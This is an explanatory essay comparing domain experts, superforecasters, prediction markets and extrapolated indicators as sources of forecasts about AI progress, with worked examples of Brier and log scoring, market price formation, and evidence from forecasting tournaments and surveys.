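# Experts, market participants and indicators as bases for forecasts about AI

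## Who is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

People who make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) in government, business or research need to estimate what it will be able to do and when. They can ask specialists, look up the price on a prediction market (an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens), or take the median of forecasts that many volunteers have submitted to a website. They can also extrapolate a regularly measured quantity, such as a benchmark score or spending on computing power. Researchers have begun to collect forecasts from several of these sources on the same AI questions and check them against events, though the record is still short.

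In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. One question concerned AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The specialists did better on this question, but they also thought the outcome very unlikely. How much credit they deserve depends on who was in each group and how misses are scored.

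### The people, the prices and the measurements

A domain expert is a person whom a researcher picks for professional knowledge of AI or of a field that AI affects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest current panel of such experts, known as LEAP, which has answered repeated surveys since June 2025. Its first three rounds drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The recruiters looked at citations, papers at leading conferences, and jobs at AI companies or think tanks, none of which concerns forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports an earlier survey, acknowledges that its respondents knew AI but had no known unusual skill at forecasting in general.

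Superforecasters, unlike experts, are chosen for their forecasting record. Most of LEAP's 60 earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The IARPA questions were about geopolitics, and it is unclear whether the skill carries over to AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

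The word "non-expert" therefore covers two very different groups. A superforecaster is a non-expert on AI, and so is a member of the public with no forecasting record. LEAP surveys both, but superforecasters spend more time on it. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. LEAP's public sample also consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so a randomly chosen member of the public might well do worse. The word "expert" is ambiguous too. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the experts are ten people whom Metaculus, a website that collects crowd forecasts, hired because they had forecast well before. They are skilled generalists, much closer to superforecasters than to AI researchers.

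The typical market participant is an ordinary trader or investor with no special knowledge of AI and no proven record. A market price can differ from this person's opinion. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) obtained trading records for the 2024 presidential election from Kalshi, an American exchange. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, yet Kalshi's prices favoured Donald Trump. An active minority set the price: traders with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home areas. Evidence that experts beat the typical market participant is therefore not evidence that they beat the market. These findings come from an election, however, and may not hold for a thinly traded AI contract. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026)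 points out that correcting a bad price takes informed traders who are willing to trade, and such a contract may not have them.

A crowd forecast is the average or median of many people's stated forecasts, with no trading. In the simple version, casual participants therefore count as much as devoted ones.

Unlike an expert or a market participant, an indicator is a measurement, and it becomes a forecast only when someone adds a rule. Suppose a benchmark score stands at 60 and has risen 10 points a year. Extending the line gives 80 in two years. To get the probability that the score will then exceed 75, the forecaster must also estimate how far such extensions usually miss. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability is about 69%. The forecaster chose the benchmark, the straight line and the error margin, and changing any of them would change the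 result. Indicators are still useful because overall progress can be steadier than the individual advances behind it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) observed that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. It also cited a long study of politics in which experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations.

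### From a probability to a score

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a stated event. Resolution settles the question once the outcome is known, counting the event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event happens, the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for knowing nothing.

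Why square the gap? Because squaring makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the Brier score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She cannot change the term p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and LEAP ties cash prizes to such rules for this reason.

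The log score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher (closer to zero) is better. The 70% forecast scores −0.36 and the 20% forecast −1.61. The log score differs most from the Brier score when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If the Olympiad forecast is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, which are both very poor and fairly close. Their log scores, −2.45 and −3.77, are much further apart because the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, while a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity. This heavier penalty arguably makes the log score more useful to anyone who cares about unlikely events with large consequences.

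Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. It is necessary but far from sufficient. If 40 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who says 40% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 70% to fifty, of which 35 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 happen. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.24, because only the second separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

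A market that is well calibrated on one subject may not be on another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) used prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, another large exchange, and found that prices on political questions are too close to 50%, and that the error varies with topic and with the time left until resolution. This is a reason not to assume that markets with a good record on other subjects will be well calibrated on AI.

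A score means little without something to compare it with. Critics described Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions as "near chance". Metaculus replied that it is questionable to treat a Brier score of 0.207 as akin to a coin flip. The reply is partly right, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 71% or 29% would average 0.207, which reflects some knowledge but not a lot. How good that is depends on how hard the questions were, which the score doesn't measure.

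### What "a better basis" can mean

Someone who calls experts a better basis for AI forecasts than superforecasters may mean that an expert picked from the panel is likely to be more accurate than a given superforecaster, or may be comparing the two groups' average forecasts. These claims differ because averaging forecasts improves the Brier score by itself. In the earlier example of 70% and 20% forecasts, if the event happens, the two people's scores average (0.09 + 0.64)/2 = 0.365, while their mean forecast of 45% scores about 0.30. The difference is exactly the variance of their forecasts. A group's mean forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and the improvement grows with their disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. Comparing one group's average forecast with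 another group's individual forecasts therefore unfairly favors the first group.

The result of comparing two groups' forecasts can depend on how each group's forecasts are combined. This partly explains the claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 30%. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, two forum writers and a research consultancy (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) re-examined the study behind the claim. The analysts' forecasts came from their own prediction market. The rival forecasting project beat that market with its best aggregation method, which weighted people by past accuracy and other traits and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. Discussion in the comments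 then revealed that the study had no pool made up of superforecasters alone. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, has since said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

A further meaning, which matters most to someone who already has a forecast, is whether the new source adds anything to it. Even a less accurate source can do so. Suppose the errors in one source's estimates have a variance of 1, those in another's have a variance of 2, and the errors are independent and centred on zero. The plain average of the two estimates has an error variance of (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, lower than either alone. An accurate source can also add nothing, if it repeats what one already knew. ForecastBench, a test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues built to score AI systems on a standard set of forecasting questions,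 includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current price, so a forecaster who copies the price will look as good as the market. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked how many did better than copying. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Two came close, one of which was the median of a group of superforecasters.

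### Why AI is hard to score

Few AI questions have resolved. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament, outcomes were known for 38 of 172 questions, only some of them about AI, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Scores from small samples are noisy. The ten skilled forecasters in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* had a mean Brier score of 0.157 over 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019. Their median score was 0.0225, so they did well on most questions, and a few bad misses account for most of the mean. With the same scatter and only four questions, the standard error would be about 0.12, which is as large as the gap between experts' and superforecasters' scores on the Olympiad question. Adding or dropping a handful of questions can therefore reverse a ranking. Comparing two groups on the same questions removes some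 of this noise, because a surprising outcome worsens both groups' scores.

AI outcomes also move together. The 2022 tournament had four resolved questions on what AI systems could do, three about benchmark scores and one about the Olympiad, and progress came faster than forecasters expected on all four. The same improvement in language models lay behind much of that progress, so anyone who underrated it would have missed on all four questions. If n questions have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions carry as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. Scoring one question every day doesn't add independent evidence either. The markets Crane and Strumpf studied had daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 on the 2024 national race, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for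 the poll-based models, but all of those scores depend on a single outcome, and a forecaster who leaned towards Trump for foolish reasons would also have beaten the models.

The wording of questions also causes problems. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which has been open since that year, is about the same Olympiad. The July 2025 result did not settle it because the systems involved were not open-source, and the crowd's estimate afterwards stood at 28 August 2026. Two people with identical views about AI and mathematics could have received opposite scores, depending on which version they had answered. LEAP supplies resolution criteria in advance to prevent such problems, but its team still dropped a question about AI in school teaching because respondents had misread it. The organisers also misdescribed another question, whose resolution depends on the panellists'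 later judgements. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for correcting the description.

The questions people most want answered are the last to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the difficulty as slow feedback on accuracy combined with a lack of good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes. LEAP mixes questions that resolve within months with others that run to 2040, to see whether people who do well on the short-run questions hold distinctive views about the long-run ones. This assumes that short-run skill is informative about long-run judgement, which nobody has yet shown. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 was close to zero, so a forecaster's good score on resolved questions gives little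 reason, so far, to prefer her view on unresolved ones.

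## How a market turns traders' views into a probability

Experts and superforecasters state their probabilities directly, but traders in a prediction market only offer to buy and sell, so anyone who wants a forecast has to infer it from the price.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain company releases a new AI model by 31 December, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the release is 60% likely should value the contract at about 60 cents. On the exchange's list of open offers, the lowest selling price is 46 cents and the highest buying price is 44. She can buy immediately at 46 cents (a market order), for an expected profit of 14 cents per contract, or offer to buy at 45 cents (a limit order) and wait for a seller to accept. If she buys at 46 cents from someone who doesn't already own a contract, that person puts up the other 54 cents. The exchange holds the dollar until the question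 resolves, then pays it to whichever of them was right. Observers usually treat the last trade price, or the midpoint between the best offers, as the market's probability, here about 45%.

If she keeps buying, she uses up the offers at 46 cents, then those at 47, and the price moves towards her view. It will stop short of 60 cents if she runs out of money or doesn't want to risk more, so her influence on the price depends on how much she is able and willing to bet.

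She also needs someone to trade with, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. Some markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe a common version, in which the price of a "yes" contract is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought, and the organiser chooses b. With b at 250, buying 100 "yes" contracts in a new market moves the price from 50% to about 60%. With b at 25, the same purchase would move it to 98%.

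### Whose beliefs the price averages

It isn't obvious that a price formed in this way should equal anybody's probability, or even an average of several people's. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out a case in which it equals an average exactly. They assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that going from $100 to $200 is worth as much to a trader as going from $200 to $400. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q, and who faces a price of π, then buys the number of contracts x that maximises

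q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

She buys if she thinks the event likelier than the price implies and sells (a negative x) if she thinks it less likely. The size of her trade is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. Every purchase is somebody else's sale, so all the x's must add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

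π = Σyq / Σy.

The price is the mean belief, with each trader's belief weighted by her wealth.

Suppose nine traders have $100 each and think an event is 20% likely, while a tenth has $900 and thinks it is 80% likely. The simple average of their beliefs is 26%. The price is the average weighted by their money, (900 × 0.2 + 900 × 0.8)/1,800, or 50%. At that price the rich trader buys 1,080 contracts for $540, and each of the others sells her 120. If the event happens, she ends up with $1,440 and the other nine have $360 between them. If the same ten people then hold the same beliefs about a second event, its price will be 68%. If the first event had not happened, the price of the second would be 32%.

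A market price can come to give more weight to traders who have forecast well, provided that the same people keep trading and leave their winnings in. The price can also start out badly wrong, because money that traders bring from elsewhere affects it as much as money they won by forecasting. A rich newcomer with a badly mistaken view of AI will move the price until she has lost her money.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to the economist Charles Manski, who had shown that under other assumptions a price can be far from the average belief. In his example, each trader stakes a fixed budget on whichever side looks cheap. At 33 cents, a buyer's budget covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, so the market balances only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. Two thirds of traders must then think the event less than 33% likely, but the average belief could lie anywhere from about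 11% to 55%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as the worst case. When they simulated more cautious traders whose beliefs covered a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the mean. They also compared prices for American football games with the stated beliefs of some 1,300 contestants per game and found that they were close.

The fit gets worse as beliefs spread out and as the price approaches zero or $1. Both conditions are common with AI, where people disagree widely and many questions concern unlikely events. The model also leaves out traders whom the outcome would affect in other ways. A programmer worried about losing her job might buy a contract on rapid AI progress as insurance, and pay more for it than her own forecast justifies.

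### How a few traders can set the price

According to the marginal-trader argument, if money sets the price, most traders can be wrong without making the price much less accurate. Marginal traders keep their offers close to the current price, so they are the ones who trade when it is slightly too high or too low. They sell to biased traders who push the price up and buy from those who push it down.

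Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, looked for such people in a market they had run at the University of Iowa on the 1988 presidential election. Its 192 traders invested an average of about $25 each. The contracts paid out in proportion to each candidate's share of the vote, so prices forecast vote shares, not the chance of winning. The market's forecast came within one percentage point of George Bush's margin of victory.

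The traders' preferences coloured their judgment. After the third debate, 80% of those who supported Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, thought Dukakis had done better, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters. Traders also tended to buy contracts on the candidate they preferred. But Forsythe and colleagues identified 22 traders who had repeatedly made offers within two cents of the market price or had their offers accepted, and these traders showed no sign of favouring their own candidate. They invested $56 on average and had a median return of 9.6%, compared with $21 and zero for the other traders.

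Twenty-two people in one election is a small sample. A trader who keeps offers to buy below the price and sell above it also earns the difference, so part of that return may have come from patience rather than political insight.

The Kalshi records that Crane and Strumpf obtained are far larger. Traders with more than 5,000 trades supplied 79% of the volume, put 64% of their money in the main contract on Trump, and had the highest returns of any group, though a single election can't show whether that was skill or luck. A comparison with PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, is more informative. If markets are accurate because well-informed traders outweigh the others, such a limit should make prices less accurate. PredictIt's daily Brier score on the 2024 national race, 0.219, was worse than those of the markets without a limit, though still better than the poll-based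 models'. Its traders had also followed their party more closely in 2016, when registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%.

Evidence from Polymarket covers many subjects besides elections. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million accounts that had traded $13.76 billion. They tested whether each account had done better than it would have by choosing sides at random, and concluded that 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. According to The Jerusalem Post, these traders tend to be the first to react to new information. Some of them may have been lucky. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that only 44% of the traders identified as skilled still looked skilled on data that the researchers had not used to identify them.

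The small group of traders that sets the price resembles superforecasters more than domain experts, because its members gained their influence through results rather than professional knowledge. Some may well be AI specialists, while others may be good generalists or people who read the news very quickly. Nobody has shown what the mix is on AI contracts.

### Do markets beat simply asking people?

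Markets and surveys are hard to compare because different people take part in each. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 2,400 volunteers either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. The volunteers forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. The teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers left superforecasters out of the comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

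Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' combined forecasts beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result for calibration. The advantage was clearest in the early stages of long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov says the reduction in error was 10–20%.

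That experiment still used different people for each method, and some of them could talk to teammates. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used the same people for both. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market and required each to state a probability before placing an order. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no questions. It used an older Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, where always answering 50% scores 0.5. Market prices scored 0.227 and the simple average of stated beliefs scored 0.283.

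Dana and colleagues then used only the most recent fifth of the beliefs, gave much more weight to people who had been accurate before, and pushed the combined probability p towards 0 or 1 by replacing it with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This turns 70% into 84%, for example. The rule came from an earlier year's data, so they hadn't fitted it to these questions. The score improved to 0.210, slightly better than the market's, though the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15).

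Combining these beliefs with the market price also gave 0.210, but this time the improvement on the price alone was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The average gain was the same in both cases, but it varied about half as much from question to question when the price was included. The price evidently didn't reflect everything the traders knew, although in theory it should have. This may be because the market weighted traders by their play money, while the algorithm weighted them by their track records.

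A later experiment suggests that who forecasts matters more than whether they use a market or a poll. In the tournament's fourth season, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared the two methods among superforecasters and among ordinary volunteers. The Brier scores for 136 questions, again on the scale from 0 to 2, were as follows.

| | Ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
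| Team polls, weighted | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Superforecasters improved accuracy by 21% overall, although there were far fewer of them. Even the simple average of their stated probabilities beat the weighted combination of the volunteers' by 15%. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. The comparison between methods is less reliable for the superforecasters, who partly chose their method, than for the volunteers, whom the researchers assigned mostly at random.

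These experiments don't establish how well a large exchange would forecast AI developments, because they all used play money and geopolitical questions. Atanasov acknowledges in *Scientific American* that real money and thousands of traders might have improved the market's performance.

### Thin trading, fees, wording and locked-up money

The marginal-trader argument assumes that a market attracts marginal traders, who go where they can make money. Forsythe and colleagues ran seven more election markets after 1988, and the one that forecast badly, on a Senate race in Illinois, had attracted little interest. Kalshi's prices did well on the 2024 presidential race, but its 24 contracts on House districts drew less than $250,000 in total and had a worse Brier score than FiveThirtyEight's polling model (0.241 compared with 0.192). A trader who believed the model could have made a profit, but too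 few people traded on it to correct the prices.

In the tournament's third season, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either a market with an automated market maker or one where people traded only with each other. Prices were more accurate with the automated market maker, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

Heavily traded markets aren't always more accurate. An essay in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, examined 6,797 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author judged potentially useful. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, the heavily traded ones were more accurate, but among shorter ones, trading volume had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The author suggests that popular subjects may attract poorly informed traders,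 and that a few large bets may account for some of the volume.

Trading fees can leave small pricing errors uncorrected. Suppose everyone agrees that an event is 97% likely and the contract costs 95 cents. Buying it gains 2 cents on average, so a 2-cent fee removes the profit from correcting the price. An error of this size hardly matters at 50%, but at the extremes it can make up most of the forecast. For example, a price of 3 cents might correspond to a true probability of 1% or 5%.

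A contract pays according to its rules, so its price is a forecast of the outcome those rules specify. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI resolve according to Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A trader who considers one model much more capable, but expects voters to prefer another, should bet on the second. The Asterisk essay objects that AI experts don't regard Arena as a credible measure. Even if they are right, the price may still be a good forecast of the ranking.

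Locking up money distorts long-range forecasts the most. Suppose a trader is 90% sure of an event that would pay her $1 in ten years, and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The contract is worth 0.90/1.05¹⁰, or about $0.55, to her today. If she alone set the price, an observer who read it as a probability would think she was only about 55% sure.

The same discount applies to a "no" contract, which is worth 0.10/1.05¹⁰ to her, about 6 cents, so she will bet against the event only if "yes" costs more than 94 cents. At any price from 55 to 94 cents, she does best not to trade. The width of this range is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the return she requires and t is the number of years, and doesn't depend on her belief. At 5%, it is 39 percentage points for a ten-year contract, about 5 points for a one-year contract and less than half a point for a one-month contract. Even if every trader in the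 ten-year contract were 90% sure of the event and required a 5% return, none would have a reason to correct a price of 60 cents.

An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on the money traders have staked. A trader who expects others to adopt her view soon can also plan to sell her contract early. Without interest or the prospect of an early sale, a real-money price for an event ten years away, such as the arrival of AGI by 2036, is a poor guide to what traders believe.

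### The AI contracts on offer

Most of the AI contracts with real money behind them concern much shorter periods. The Asterisk essay counted dozens of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket about which company would have the top model on a given date, with $25 million traded in total. That is small for these exchanges, where traders staked $288 million on whether the US government would shut down. But even if there were 100 such AI contracts, they would average $250,000 each, as much as all of Kalshi's House contracts combined, though a few popular ones may account for most of the trading. The essay concludes that these markets are too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, because the exchanges design them for people who like to bet.

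Contracts on release dates are more useful to someone waiting for a particular product. They depend heavily on a company's plans, though, and a company can delay a finished model for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, lets users write their own questions, so anyone can open a market on AGI or other distant events. Its traders give up no interest by waiting ten years, but their play money is limited, so they may still prefer questions that pay off sooner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite a study of American football in which play-money and real-money prices were about equally accurate. However, football traders find out every week whether they were right, while traders in an AGI market may wait decades.

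Nobody appears to have published an accuracy score for AI contracts as a group on any of the three sites. The Asterisk essay scores all the contracts it classes as "useful" together, and AI contracts are a small part of that total. It finds that the accuracy of the whole group improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. It also finds too few matching questions to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold or with the crowd forecasts on Metaculus.

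Such a score would need careful interpretation because AI outcomes are correlated. If one company's model stays on top for ten weeks, a price near 100% scores well on all ten weekly contracts, even if no trader foresaw anything. For now, the evidence for trusting market prices on AI comes mostly from markets on elections and geopolitics.

### When insiders trade

Employees of a company may know when it will release a product, which can be a weakness or a strength of a contract on the release date, depending on one's purpose. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* found that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, the usual form of a release contract. In one case it discusses, which the US futures regulator has taken up, a US Army service member traded on classified intelligence about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás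 Maduro.

It is unclear how often employees of AI companies do the same. Polymarket's public records show what each account bought and when, but not who employs its owner. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, as possible insiders, based on statistical evidence that falls short of proof. They also concluded that insiders had traded on too few events to explain the accuracy of prices in general, according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

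How far one insider can move a price depends on how much money other traders have. In the earlier example, ten traders with $1,800 between them set a price of 50%. If an employee with $200 joins them and is certain that the event will happen, the wealth-weighted average rises only to 55%. If the others had $200 between them, it would rise to 75%. Real traders may also notice the purchase and revise their own beliefs, which would move the price further. Or they may stop making offers for fear of trading against somebody who knows more, which would leave the market thinner.

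Insiders' trades make a price better informed, but they don't make it an expert forecast in the sense that matters for most questions about AI. An employee who knows that a launch is set for Tuesday can trade on the date without any judgement about where the technology is going. Her trade helps people who want to know the date, but it gives them very little information about what the model will be able to do, and none about contracts on 2030 or 2035, because nobody knows those outcomes yet.

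## How expert knowledge becomes a forecast, and what distorts it

AI specialists often know things that traders don't. Someone who works at an AI lab may see results months before publication, know how much computing power the next model will get, and hear which approaches colleagues have given up on. A specialist elsewhere may know that a benchmark's answer key contains errors, which makes a perfect score meaningless, or that a famous problem is close to being solved.

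How much this helps depends on the question. In the earlier example, a benchmark score stands at 60 and rises by 10 points a year. A trader who extends that trend, with the same margin of error, would put the chance of a score above 75 in a year at about 31%. A researcher who has watched an unreleased model score 78 only has to judge whether her company will release it in time, and might say 90%. Like the insiders who trade on release dates, she has much less of an advantage on questions about the distant future.

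Insiders' forecasts may depend less on inside information than one would expect. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who began to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work) sooner around the time he joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo says he changed his forecast mostly because he thought the question through again, not because of what he learned on the job.

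In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018), an AI researcher, scored his own predictions. His Brier score was 0.22, which he calls slightly better than chance. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers. He did worse where he relied on conversations with a few optimistic experts, or on a sense that a subfield was fashionable. His own knowledge seems to have helped him more than other experts' enthusiasm did, though this is one person's record over one year.

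### When experts forecast well

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing the forecasts of political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Nearly 300 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him tens of thousands of probability estimates. As noted earlier, they did worse than crude statistical extrapolations. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, particularly on long-range questions.

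Under the review of forecasting studies by technicalities and colleagues, one co-author reports, after checking, that the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's main comparison also had doctorates and were specialists forecasting outside their precise area, though people sometimes remember the book as showing that well-informed amateurs match experts. The experts did far better than a group of undergraduates, so professional knowledge did seem to help, even if narrower specialisation added little. If AI is similar, a robotics researcher might forecast progress in language models about as well as the people who build them.

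In a 1992 review, James Shanteau concluded that experts judge reliably in some professions, including weather forecasting, chess and livestock judging, and unreliably in others, including stockbroking, clinical psychology and intelligence analysis. The reliable experts tend to face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein similarly argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain usable patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

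AI research meets these conditions only for some questions. Someone who trains models every week often sees within days whether a change has worked, so her hunch about the next experiment may well be good. She has had less practice at predicting next year's benchmark scores, because each year gives her only one set of results to learn from. Forecasts of AGI meet neither condition, because AGI will arrive at most once and a researcher who predicts it for 2045 may not learn for decades whether she was right.

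AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) similarly judged that AI has several features of the fields in which experts predict badly, although the group had not examined the evidence in depth. It also warned against concluding that experts forecast badly in general, since physicists predicted the Higgs boson and chemists routinely predict the outcomes of reactions.

But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a specialist can partly make up for missing feedback by calculating. If she writes down how much computing power a result needs and how fast the price of computing falls, she can check each assumption against data long before the forecast resolves.

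### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known evidence against experts, the claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, comes from a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with a rival project's best algorithm for combining forecasts. The study didn't test superforecasters separately.

Good Judgment puts the actual difference at 34.7%, over 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. This is the reduction in the Brier score, from 0.23 to 0.15. The 30% figure had appeared in a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed. Ignatius may have seen partial results or data from the previous year, and Good Judgment says it doesn't know which.

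The Good Judgment Project's own market had only matched the analysts' market, so much of the project's lead over the analysts probably came from the algorithm. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that supports this, putting the project's lead over the analysts' market at 25 or 30 percent, about the margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market. Matching the analysts is different from beating them, though it is still impressive for volunteers who had no secret information.

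Good Judgment's indirect defence is that superforecasters had their own market the following year, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that superforecasters would also have beaten the analysts in a contest between two markets. But the results come from different years and different questions, and the superforecasters' market and the algorithm may still have differed in accuracy by an amount too small to detect.

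It is also doubtful that the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting. A commenter on the review, who has written about forecasting in government, points out that analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from her usual work. Commenters also suggest that analysts may give secret information too much weight, and that the project's volunteers may have tried harder because they received gift cards.

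The claim is therefore weak evidence about experts who forecast in their own field, and technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies of such experts. In the best of these studies, skilled forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers thought that expertise might matter more in machine learning, because predicting what larger models will do requires understanding how models improve with scale. They were only 40% confident of this.

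### How the wording moves the answer

Most of what is known about AI researchers' forecasts comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers contact people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They also give random subsets of respondents different versions of the same question, so any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

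In one version of the question, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of some achievement to reach 10%, 50% and 90% ("fixed probabilities"). In the other, they give the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years ("fixed years"). A person with a settled view would give consistent answers either way. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, the forecast chance of "high-level machine intelligence" reached 50% after 17 years in the first version and 34 in the second.

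The 2016 survey had shown the same pattern. When the organisers asked for the date of a 50% chance, the median answer was 40 years away, but when they asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. But for ten questions about narrower tasks, Levermore (2023) found that the fixed-years version gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. One possible explanation for the general pattern is that respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years take them as the range that the organisers consider reasonable, and place their own uncertainty somewhere in the middle.

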